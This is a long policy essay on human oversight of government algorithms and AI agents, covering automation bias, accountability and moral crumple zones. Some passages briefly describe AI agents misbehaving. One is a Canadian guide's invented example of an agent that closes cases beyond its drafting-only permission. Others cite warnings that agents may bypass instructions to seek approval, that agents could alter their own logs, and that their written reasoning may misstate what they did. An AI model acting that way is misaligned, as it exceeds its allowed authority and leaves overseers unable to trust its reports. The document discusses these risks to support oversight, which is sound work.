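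Still, real employers also reward results, and the follow-up interviews suggest this affects how people review. The 13 professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system, and for feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. In the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the decisions people and AI make together. Testing only the model would have missed the professionals' own preferences, which influenced the choices equally whether the model was fair, generic or absent.

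### Training, explanations and having to answer for the result

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming automation bias in the Act. Awareness seems a weak remedy, since the professionals in the European experiment followed the generic model as readily as the fair one despite the warning. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed earlier studies and reported that training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but can't eliminate it. The bias persisted even after researchers told people to verify the system's output.

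Explanations have a mixed record too. They had no effect on the Dutch officers' trust in the recommendations. In some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and in one of these the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Another study found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

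Whether an explanation reduces over-reliance may depend on its design. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations do so only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has a reason to check. In a benefits office, a list of 40 weighted factors would probably not meet these conditions. A screen that puts the claimant's payslip beside the income figure the system used might, because the caseworker could compare the two numbers in seconds.

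Another option is to prompt people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Several studies have tried this, and Green considers it one of the more promising ways to improve how people use algorithms. It takes longer, since the official has to assess the case herself first.

Having to answer for the result can also make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability, or expecting to have to justify oneself to others, reduced automation bias. They thought this especially relevant to judges and other highly visible officials. The effect presumably depends on what people must justify. If they must explain only their disagreements with the computer, as Polish counsellors did, they may be more likely to agree with it.

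### What may carry over to language models

Most of these experiments used systems that gave a score, a grade or a yes/no prediction. Officials now also use language models, which write fluent text and can supply reasons for almost any answer. There is less evidence on officials using these models, so applying the older results to them requires some judgement.

The findings about people seem the most likely to carry over to language models. A caseworker would be no less inclined to accept advice that fits her prejudices when it comes from a language model, and a model that produces persuasive reasons might make it easier. The finding that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers is also more worrying when the system writes an explanation every time.

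The low rate of agreement in the European experiment is less likely to carry over. Those professionals compared two strangers on six characteristics, a task most people think they can do without help. A clerk who rejects a finished letter has to write a new one, which takes more effort than choosing the other applicant. That extra effort may partly explain the light editing in New Zealand's Copilot trial.

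Repeated use may also wear down a reviewer's attention, which a short experiment cannot easily show. In an opinion article, the social psychologist Spatola reports from his own research that people relied on systems more over time when the systems gave them direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. When the systems later gave incorrect guidance, these people were less able to spot even obvious errors. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it is a reason to run longer tests on officials but cannot be used to estimate how much they would miss.

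Spatola also found that advice from human experts still influenced people more than advice from algorithms, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference. The tasks differed, and attitudes to AI may be changing quickly, so an agency would be unwise to assume its staff will respond to a new system as participants in an older experiment did.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

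Green concluded that governments should stop treating human oversight as the main protection against bad algorithms. He used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the system produces a particular prediction or decision, which is the work of a case reviewer. His criticism therefore does not apply to a system owner who decides whether the agency should use the system.

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools used in American criminal justice and in Allegheny County. He sorted them by the main principle each applied to oversight:

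- **Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions**, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objected that a nominal reviewer is enough to avoid the letter of such a law. Twelve of these documents gave people a right to human intervention afterwards, which Green thought came too late and reached too few people.
- **Fourteen emphasised human discretion.** They included Canada's directive and earlier New Zealand reports on algorithms. Green objected that people who are free to override an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail.
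- **Seven required "meaningful" human involvement.** None of them defined it precisely, but they suggested that reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green objected that the first already applies in most high-stakes settings without improving results, that explanations do not reliably help people understand, and that people give extra weight to whatever the algorithm highlights.

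Green found the documents through searches for recent laws, academic articles, news stories and material on controversial American tools. The sample was not random, so the counts do not represent every government's policies. But his argument does not depend on the proportions, because if reviewers cannot do what the policies expect of them, the number of policies hardly matters.

Green also thought the reviewer's job was contradictory. Governments often adopt an algorithm because they think it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one unaided. He cited Bainbridge, who described the problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation".

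This argument is strongest for pure predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date, because the reviewer can't look up the answer. It is weaker for many errors in public administration. A caseworker may be much worse than a computer at sorting a million claims but still able to see that a system has counted someone's annual bonus as monthly pay.

### Legitimising poor tools and shifting the blame

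Green's second criticism was that requiring a reviewer makes a poor system easier to defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of being arrested again, in sentencing. The court was worried about errors, bias and the defendant's right to a fair process, but it allowed the tool provided that judges kept their discretion and received a list of the concerns people had raised about it.

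The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green pointed out that if a score can never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can change one, the court's concerns about its quality remain. He thought the court should have examined the tool more closely instead of relying on judges to make up for its faults.

Reviewers can also take the blame for decisions made far above them. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that supplied the system blamed its users, the police chief blamed a careless investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department had chosen to use it anyway. Green saw this as part of a longer pattern,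 which Elish and others have described, of operators taking the blame for failures in systems that more powerful people designed.

The detective was still at fault because he could have investigated properly, but a forum that blamed only him would have left the system running. Green argued that even reviewers who caught every error would not solve this problem, because their success would make it harder to object to a system that an agency should not use at all, such as one that puts a whole neighbourhood under surveillance.

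### What an agency would have to show first

Green proposed what he called institutional oversight, in which an agency would have to justify a high-stakes system in writing, with evidence for any human oversight it plans, and then obtain public approval before using it. He did not want to ban algorithms from government or let them run without reviewers.

The agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that no amount of accuracy or review could make it acceptable. If it does not, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness here means that rigorous tests have shown it to be accurate and fair, that outsiders can inspect it, and that the evidence is strong enough for the harm an error could do. Green combined the two considerations as follows:

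| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help where rigorous research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help where rigorous research shows a benefit |

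A yearly renewal that depends on one confirmed fact would belong in the left column, and a decision about whether to investigate a family would belong in the right. Many uses fall in between, and Green described the table as a spectrum.

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to test the two together. Researchers would start with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and use the results to improve the design. They would then test the officials who will do the work. The agency could introduce the system only if the results suggested that it would improve decisions and that people could oversee it. After that, the agency would keep monitoring the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

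The report would then go to the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government was an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It requires city departments to report on surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggested the existing American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

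Under this process, Poland's ministry would have had to publish its scoring rules and show that counsellors could correct a profile in a five-minute interview. Australia's health department would have had to trial its funding algorithm before launch. Green found no policy at the time that required an agency to test reviewers and an algorithm together before deployment, and the EU AI Act does not clearly require it either.

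A national tax office could afford the experiments the proposal requires, but a small municipality that buys the same software as 50 others could not sensibly repeat them all. The agency would also produce the evidence for a system it already wants, as Canadian departments do when they score their own risks. Public approval should help counter this bias, but few councillors could tell a good experiment from a bad one, and Green acknowledged that getting the public to take part in governing algorithms is still an open challenge. The process would work better if an independent body designed the tests and agencies shared the results.

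### Designing oversight to expect failure

Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, starts from similar evidence about reviewers' failings but concentrates on the rules around them. His *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) borrows from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections and let courts review official decisions because they expect people in power to make mistakes or act badly. Laux would likewise design AI oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

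His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, giving them mandates that expire, and having several people decide together. In a benefits agency, a reviewer might have to record reasons for a sample of the recommendations they accept, as well as for those they reject. Reviewers could rotate, so that nobody approves the same system's output for years. Two people could assess the riskiest cases separately. These measures would deal with the problem in Poland, where reviewers had to explain only their disagreements with the system, and might slow the loss of attention that Spatola describes.

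Laux also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects one already made. A caseworker who must approve every refusal provides the first kind, and an official who hears complaints provides the second. The distinction matters when an agency chooses its safeguards, because a complaints officer never sees errors that nobody reports.

This proposal requires less of an agency before launch than Green's does. But rotating reviewers and having them decide together will not help much if none of them can detect the system's errors, a gap that Green's proposal would fill. An agency could sensibly do both, testing whether reviewers catch errors and then designing their work on the assumption that they will sometimes miss them.

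### The case for keeping reviewers

The evidence against reviewers is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He acknowledged that Allegheny's screeners overrode many faulty scores, and they also kept the racial gap smaller than the tool alone would have. The Dutch experiments found no general tendency to obey algorithms, and Selten and colleagues saw officers' discretion as a possible check on faulty advice. Green also agreed that better design could improve reviewers' performance.

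He would reply that an agency should have to show that its own reviewers are among the successful ones. That is reasonable, but the test should compare realistic alternatives. Reviewers who catch only a third of a system's errors may be a poor safeguard and still be better than no reviewers. Officials who decide without the system make errors too, and if an agency cannot afford enough of them, claimants will wait longer.

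Public law is a separate reason to keep a person in the process. An algorithm could pass all of Green's tests in an agency that has no legal power to let it decide. His table could also conflict with Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated refusals of benefits however accurate the system is.

But the law needs an identifiable decision-maker, and a statute can give that role to a commissioner rather than to the clerk who checks the output. The commissioner then answers for the decision to adopt the system. Naming the clerk instead may meet the formal requirement but leave that decision unexamined, which is the shift of blame that Green described.

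Reviewers may also matter for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A person about to lose her disability benefit may want to explain her situation to someone who can understand it and respond. Green took this interest seriously, citing the philosophical argument that justice for individuals requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context, and surveys in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. He also noted the view that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable.

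An experiment that counts errors cannot measure a claimant's interest in being heard. Even if the algorithm and the official would reach the same result, she may have a legitimate complaint that nobody listened to her. But most case reviewers only look at a file on a screen, and the claimant never learns their names. Being heard requires a conversation, or at least a written exchange, with an official who can change the result, preferably before the payment stops.

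### Where the two sides differ

Green and the defenders of human oversight agree that a clerk should not approve everything and that an official should decide cases that require discretion. They disagree mainly about who must prove that oversight works, and when. Under the AI Act, a municipality may start using a benefits system without measuring how many errors Marta, its caseworker, catches. Green would presume that she will catch too few, and would not let the municipality use the system until it showed otherwise.

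The choice between these positions depends partly on which mistake is easier to undo. If a tool that sorts incoming letters is badly supervised, the municipality can correct the sorting the next week, so it may reasonably start using the tool and measure as it goes. If a system wrongly refuses people rent money, some will lose their homes before monitoring reveals a pattern, so the case for testing Marta first is much stronger.

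## AI agents: oversight when actions outnumber reviewers

A municipality can test whether Marta catches errors because its benefits system gives her one recommendation per application. An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases, email and payment systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains that generative AI may describe what to do, whereas an agent can attempt to do it.

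Suppose the municipality uses an agent to process changes of address for people who receive a rent allowance. For each person, the agent reads the message, checks the population register, recalculates the allowance, updates the payment, writes to the tenant and closes the file. With 300 messages a day, that makes 1,800 actions. If Marta spent 30 seconds approving each one, she would need 15 hours a day. If she looked only at the closed files, she would see each case after the payment had changed and the letter had gone out. The letter might also look correct even if the agent had picked the wrong person from the register, because every later step would use that person's details.

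Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, concludes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that continuous human oversight of everything AI agents do becomes impractical at scale. Asking people to approve every action also tires them and encourages automation bias. Much of the oversight therefore has to happen before an agent starts, when someone decides what it may do, and afterwards, when people read samples of its logs. While it runs, someone must be able to stop it.

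### Why occasional approval fits agents badly

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked whether public bodies could oversee agents with the structures they already have. They reviewed the research literature, and Schmitz interviewed six German officials from six agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal. From the literature they drew five things that an agency needs:

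- **Distributed implementation** means dividing responsibility among the units an agent connects. An agent that answers questions from the public may involve the IT department, customer service and the unit that holds the data.
- **Visibility** means knowing which agents exist and watching what they do closely enough to intervene.
- **Evaluation** means testing the whole system on the real task before launch and comparing it with how staff do the work now.
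- **Security** means protecting the agent from people who try to manipulate it or extract data through it.
- **Auditing** means having outsiders check that the agency's visibility, evaluation and security meet proper standards. Schmitz and colleagues found no well-established framework for auditing agents.

The officials described oversight that was designed for projects and mostly stopped once a system had approval. Data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility each had their own unit or officer, often separate from the departments doing the work, with the power to veto a project. Project teams consulted them at specific points, such as when starting a project, using a new kind of data or moving to the next stage of testing. Relations between the teams and these units were often adversarial, and some officials admitted to trimming their plans before showing them to the units. Only one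 interviewee knew of a body in their agency with formal authority specifically over AI.

This can work for software that changes twice a year. An agent produces events constantly, and Schmitz and colleagues argue that the burden of passing them between departments and compliance units, already prohibitive, would grow sharply. In the municipality, the data protection officer might approve the agent's access to the population register in March. If the agent began looking up tenants' relatives in June, nobody would call the officer back, because no new project would have started.

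Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the daily oversight must move to the department that uses the agent, with some central coordination. Marta would then have to watch the agent as well as do her casework. But the same interviewees said that staff outside the digital units often had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and regarded overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. Schmitz and colleagues recognise that these staff would need new skills. They suggest designing the screens with caseworkers, using the terms caseworkers use at work, and giving technical specialists separate tools for examining logs.

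The study's six officials volunteered from a course that Schmitz coordinated, so they cannot represent German government, let alone other countries. They described how their agencies handled other digital projects, so the study is better evidence about current approval procedures than about how agents will affect them. In a presentation covered by Government Transformation's *Scaling Agentic AI in Government*, a speaker named Lowe similarly said that fragmented approval structures made it hard to identify who could approve an AI programme and who was responsible for carrying it out.

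### Two government trials

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) plans to trial agents that fill in forms, make applications and book appointments for citizens, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI admin helpers to boost convenience for citizens* (2025). In January 2026, DSIT chose the AI company Anthropic to build a government assistant (AI News, 2026). Neowin's *UK to trial AI agents for public services, starting in 2027* describes a prototype phase of six to twelve months and an evaluation before each new stage.

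*UK To Trial AI Agents*, by the software vendor FormusPro, reports that taking part will be optional and that users will review and approve actions before they are final. The department can stop the project between stages. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to continue only if the technology was safe and reliable, according to Government Transformation's *Agentic AI trial to support citizens with life admin*.

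The plan would therefore make the citizen the reviewer of her own case. She has the advantage of knowing her address and income better than any official. But if the agent misreads a question about savings and she approves the form, the benefits office could treat the mistake as hers. DSIT's *AI Insights Integrated Agents* rules out critical decisions without "human expert insight", and most claimants are not experts in benefits law. The government has also suggested that when someone moves home, an agent could update their driving licence, doctor's registration and electoral roll entry together. One careless approval could then put errors in the records of three public bodies.

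In Singapore, the government's technology agency and its Cyber Security Agency experimented with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people instruct through ordinary chat apps. IMDA published advice in May 2026 that drew on their experience and that of companies such as Grab and Microsoft. IMDA warns organisations not to use OpenClaw unmodified with sensitive data or financial transactions, and not to leave it unsupervised for long periods. It recommends that staff test the agent's limits by attempting actions it is not supposed to take. It also recommends enforcing human approval through the computer system where possible, because an agent can bypass or lose track of a written instruction to ask first. These were experiments with an assistant, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would handle benefit claims.

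### What governments ask of the people in charge

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and updated it in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Chan, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). IMDA's principle is that both the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable.

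An organisation should first limit which tools and data an agent can use and how freely it can choose its own steps. As a rule of thumb, people should not give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. This matches the ordinary rule on official powers, so a caseworker who is not authorised to cancel a debt should not be able to cancel it through her agent.

People should approve the actions that matter most, such as high-stakes, irreversible or unusual ones. Dayos, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how serious an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not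 handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

The municipality could sort its own actions in the same way, but it would have to define "reversible" more carefully. Marta can restore a stopped payment in a minute, but that does not help a tenant who has already missed her rent.

IMDA also recommends blocking an action by default when the person who should approve it is unreachable. This protects the tenant if the action would stop a payment, but if it would start one, she goes without money until someone answers. A benefits agency would therefore need a different default for each case.

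IMDA is less strict about who answers for an agent than its principle suggests. It recommends giving every agent a unique identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The supervising agent is the only one of these that cannot be held to account, since a department can answer collectively.

The Government of Canada advises federal institutions to name an accountable owner for each agent, with a delegate for absences, and to pause or reassign the agent when the owner leaves unless someone else explicitly takes over. Otherwise, an agent could keep changing records months after the only person responsible for it had moved to another department. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) published an addendum on agents to its technical standard. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires agencies to identify human accountability for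 decisions that result from agents, which may include assigning a person to answer for decisions that an agent makes over several steps.

The Canadian guide also says that the mechanism that disables an agent must be outside the agent, and that the agent must not be able to alter its own logs. An invented example in the guide shows why limits need testing. An agent is allowed only to draft replies to the public, but during a surge it triggers the closure of cases because some actions in the ticketing system can automatically mark a case as resolved. The agent pauses automatically and alerts the team, and staff reopen the cases. In a real surge, an agency might have nobody free to respond to the alert.

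The Australian addendum suggests logging the reasoning that a language model writes out as it works, but IMDA warns that this reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An ombudsman investigating a wrong payment should therefore rely on the record of what the agent read, changed and sent, and treat its stated reasons with caution.

Those who set an agent's permissions and limits also make decisions that a caseworker used to make. Santoro argues that public bodies delegate judgement when they set a system's goals, so they should fix in advance what it may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone and what makes it pause. He proposes that suppliers demonstrate these limits before winning a contract. If the municipality tells its agent to close files quickly and it closes difficult ones too early, the official who set that goal should answer for it. New Zealand's requirement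 for accountable people "at every stage" suits agents better than a reviewer at the end, provided it covers that official.

### Should AI do part of the reviewing?

Even with good limits, no person will read most of the logs. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the American legal scholar Caputo proposes that AI should read them. He argues that because judges could not assess the technical substance of agencies' decisions, courts have long checked whether agencies kept records and gave reasons. He thinks AI could make more of that substance reviewable.

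In the most speculative part of Caputo's proposal, a second AI system would check every decision the first one made. It would compare similar cases, track changes over time and pass doubtful cases to people, who would concentrate on those and on setting the rules. AI researchers call this scalable oversight. Caputo's best argument is that the alternative is often no review, since agencies make millions of decisions that no outsider examines. A checking system could, for instance, search a ministry's unprocessed post for a caregiver's reply before the ministry stopped her benefit.

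The proposal assumes that software can identify hard cases. Caputo separates high-volume decisions with little discretion from technical rule-making and from choices between competing values. His first group includes deciding whether someone's condition meets the legal definition of disability. Australia's aged care assessments suggest that such decisions can require a lot of judgement, particularly for people with dementia. If the checking system classifies a difficult case as routine, no person will see it.

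It also assumes that the checking system does not share the first system's blind spots. Caputo raises this problem for internal auditors, who may have the same blind spots as the teams they review, and it could also affect two systems built on the same model. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 4,000 are wrong. Both checking systems below flag 5% of the correct decisions by mistake, but one finds 90% of the errors, while the other finds only 40% because it shares a blind spot with the system it checks.

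| | Finds 90% of errors | Finds 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions flagged | 3,600 | 1,600 |
| Correct decisions flagged | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Cases for people to review | 8,400 | 6,400 |
| Wrong decisions nobody reviews | 400 | 2,400 |
| Errors expected in a random 1,000 unflagged decisions | About 4 | About 26 |

Both systems would help, since staff who reviewed 8,400 cases chosen at random would find only about 336 errors. But the weaker system sends people less work, so a manager who looked only at workload might prefer it. The agency can discover the difference by having people carefully check a random sample of the decisions the system did not flag.

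Caputo says his proposal works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what government does. He accepts that otherwise he will have added another layer of procedure. He expects checking to cost less than deciding. That is likely when the checker compares a payslip with an income figure, but much less likely when the checker reviews a judgement about whether a family needs a visit from a social worker, because that means making the judgement again.

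### Who answers if the checking system fails

In Europe, the law would limit the use of a second AI system to flag decisions for officials to review. The system's checks do not count as human involvement, so if no official takes part in the unflagged decisions, they are solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR and the UK's new test, and the safeguards in those laws apply.

Caputo would require agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on in making rules or deciding cases. It would record who owns the system, who can authorise changes, who reviews its performance, where staff should report problems, and whether human reviewers actually use their discretion. A checking system would presumably need its own dossier and owner. A manager who owned both the checking system and the system it checks, and who had targets for speed, would have little reason to want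 the checker to find more errors.

Caputo proposes that courts then practise "deference to audit". If an agency had tested and monitored its systems to a set standard, with independent verification, a court would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable, and challengers would have to identify a specific flaw. Caputo argues that the dossier would give them the evidence to do this.

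That may be true for a charity with lawyers and a statistician. But a single tenant whose wrong refusal passed both the checking system and the audit would have to find a fault the auditors had missed. The presumption would protect the agency when its oversight had failed, although it would also give agencies a strong reason to test their systems properly.

The auditors would answer for the quality of their audit. As auditors, Caputo suggests internal audit units, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal agencies for Congress), and a central body for the most consequential systems. A senior official in the agency, not the auditors, would have chosen to let the unflagged decisions take effect unread, and should have to justify that choice with the results of the random sample.

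## What "appropriate authority" can mean

Marta, the municipal caseworker, may be able to change one tenant's result, but she doesn't decide how many results anyone reads. That authority belongs to the official who lets an AI system's unflagged decisions take effect without anyone reading them. New Zealand's phrase "appropriate authority" has to cover both jobs, so a definition should start with the separate powers that overseers can hold.

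### Five powers

The legal power to decide a case belongs to the statutory decision-maker or someone acting for them, and it is often limited. Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), Australia's non-clinical assessment delegates may approve only entry-level home support, assistive technology and home modifications.

The power to depart from an output lets an overseer reject or replace one result. The legal power to decide doesn't always include it. Australia's clinical delegates formally decide an older person's ongoing funding level but must accept the level the algorithm produces.

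The power to stop the system protects people whose files the overseer will never open. If an overseer can only override individual decisions, she may correct forty wrong refusals, but the system can still wrongly refuse the next applicant while she is on leave.

The power to obtain information means that somebody must hand over records, logs or test results when the overseer asks. If a company built the system, its contract largely determines what it must provide, as Sidney warned in Nextgov.

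Finally, someone needs the power to have the system changed or withdrawn, because an override or a pause leaves the fault in place. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that two Australian agencies had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments using automated processes, according to APO, an online library of policy research. The title of the Ombudsman's report includes the phrase "when the law is changed but the system isn't". A clerk could have restored one person's payment without bringing the software into line with the law. The government later announced A$44 million to fix known problems in the scheme, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response* (2026). Most of the money was for human decision-makers to consider each person's circumstances.

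### Who held which power

The table compares overseers in five public systems. "None known" means that neither the system's rules nor published accounts of it mention the power.

| Overseer | Decide in law | Depart from an output | Stop the system | Obtain information | Change or withdraw the system | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centre counsellor | Had the final say on a profile | Yes, with a written justification | None known | The client's answers | No | The ministry, to courts and auditors |
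| Allegheny County call screener | Yes, for calls that state rules did not settle | Yes, but needed a supervisor to drop the riskiest cases | None known | The call and the county's records | No | The county, under outside scrutiny |
| Australian aged care assessor | No | Not for ongoing levels | None known | The interview, but not the full equations at launch | No | The department blamed assessors for some errors |
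| Australian aged care delegate | Yes | Not for ongoing levels | None known | The recorded answers, but not the full equations at launch | No | The department, to the Senate and the Ombudsman |
| Australia's Minister for Aged Care | No | No | By amending the rules | From the department | By amending the rules | The minister, to Parliament |
| Business Owner at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development | Not in individual cases | None known | None known | From monitoring | The ministry must correct faults or add human involvement | The ministry must tell people affected who the owner is |
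| Ministers and senior officials behind Robodebt | Through their staff | Through their staff | Yes | From their staff and lawyers | Yes | They did, mostly after the scheme had ended |

None of the front-line staff are known to have had the power to stop a system, and the people who could change one had little contact with individual cases. Screeners in Allegheny County were the best placed of the front-line staff because they could make the decision, reject the score and check it against other records. Most of the systems in the table attracted criticism, so it may make public administration look worse than it is.

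### Formal and practical authority

Formal authority is what a law, policy or piece of software permits an overseer to do. Practical authority is what the overseer can do without a burden or penalty that would deter a conscientious person. The table mostly records formal authority, which an agency can leave intact while removing practical authority.

Productivity targets can discourage overseers from using their authority to override AI. Gaube and colleagues warn about targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly. Suppose Marta has seven hours to handle 60 files, or seven minutes for each. Overriding a recommendation takes her 28 minutes because she has to write her reasons and a new letter. If six recommendations are wrong, correcting them takes 168 minutes, which leaves time for only 36 other files. She finishes the day 18 files short and looks slow to her manager.

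Requiring justifications only for disagreement with the system, as Poland did, has a similar effect. Discipline can work without punishment. The warning on the Polish counsellors' screens that the system registered every change was probably enough to deter some of them.

Binding rules can leave an official with the legal power to decide but no power to change the result. At a Senate hearing described in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the independent senator David Pocock asked what aged care delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that their decision was "to run the algorithm" and confirm that the answers accurately represented the person. On this account, the delegate certifies the data that the algorithm uses to set the funding level. Officials could not say how often delegates had challenged a result.

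Ignorance can have the same effect, as in the Pintarich tax case, where the officer did not know the extent of his own power. A power that exists only in guidance is also insecure. Officials told the hearing that, in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government had decided to remove the aged care override, yet in May 2025 the department's guide still allowed assessors to adjust results. Egan, reporting the minister's promise of an alternative, wrote that the opposition argued only legislation could guarantee human review.

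### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes blame an overseer for an outcome the overseer had little power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

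Her main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. In an Airbus, the computers normally override any action by the pilot that would endanger the plane. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane switched to a mode that gave the pilots control without many of the usual protections. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft.

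One pilot pulled the nose up, which caused the plane to stall. His colleague tried to correct this by lowering the nose, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The plane's angle then became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, so the correct action appeared to cause the problem. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

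French investigators cited several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the aircraft gave them, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish also points to an American regulation that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, so the failure could only be the pilot's.

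Elish accepts that the pilots' actions contributed to the crash and that automated aircraft have made air travel much safer. She studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. A few accidents cannot show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

Her counterexample suggests when operators are likely to be blamed. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the press blamed the computer. By contrast, soon after a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. An official report later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and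 that Uber had disabled automatic braking.

Errors in benefits usually come to light slowly, as the Therac-25 overdoses did, which may be one reason the Robodebt inquiries reached ministers and senior officials. But an agency can create a crumple zone long before anything goes wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons for AI from earlier disasters, argues that organisations use a "human in the loop" to avoid analysing whether a technology suits a high-risk activity, leaving that judgement to the worker while the supplier disclaims responsibility for harm.

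### The matching principle

The pilots Elish describes had to answer for more than they controlled. In Robodebt, people with the power to stop the scheme went years without having to justify leaving it running. Both failures defeat the purpose of accountability in Bovens's sense. When a forum punishes someone who could not have acted differently, the next person in the job still faces the same constraints. Overlooking someone who could have acted gives that person less reason to act next time.

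People should answer for all the outcomes they had the power to influence, and only for those. In aged care, this means that assessors answer for the accuracy of what they record, the department for the weights in the algorithm, and the minister for the rules.

The less influence a person has, the smaller their duties. If Marta can only report a fault, she is accountable for whether she reported it. An official who could have asked for the error figures cannot use ignorance as an excuse. A person who removes someone else's power is accountable for doing so. When senators asked who had ended the aged care override, an official replied that the decision was "made by government". The principle requires a minister to explain that decision.

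*Don't blame me* describes a dilemma that the principle helps with. Restricting an overseer's options can make a system safer, for instance by preventing dangerous drone manoeuvres, but it also weakens the overseer's moral responsibility. The restriction may still be worthwhile, provided whoever imposed it takes on the responsibility the overseer has lost.

The principle can be reconciled with ministerial responsibility, under which ministers account to Parliament for errors they never knew about. A minister can usually influence the staffing, the rules and the choice of system, so Parliament can reasonably ask her to explain an error, even if it would be unfair to dismiss her for one clerk's mistake.

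### When several people share the power

Suppose the aged care algorithm underestimates dementia. The assessor recorded the answers correctly, the delegate followed the rules, the department built the algorithm from the data it had, and the minister relied on the department's advice. Each can truthfully say that someone else contributed to the result.

The matching principle gives each overseer something to answer for, but it can miss a task that nobody was assigned. Although Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, no independent professional had audited the algorithm's results, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. If nobody has the job of checking results, no overseer has neglected it. The head of the agency should therefore answer for how the agency divides the powers, including any it leaves unassigned.

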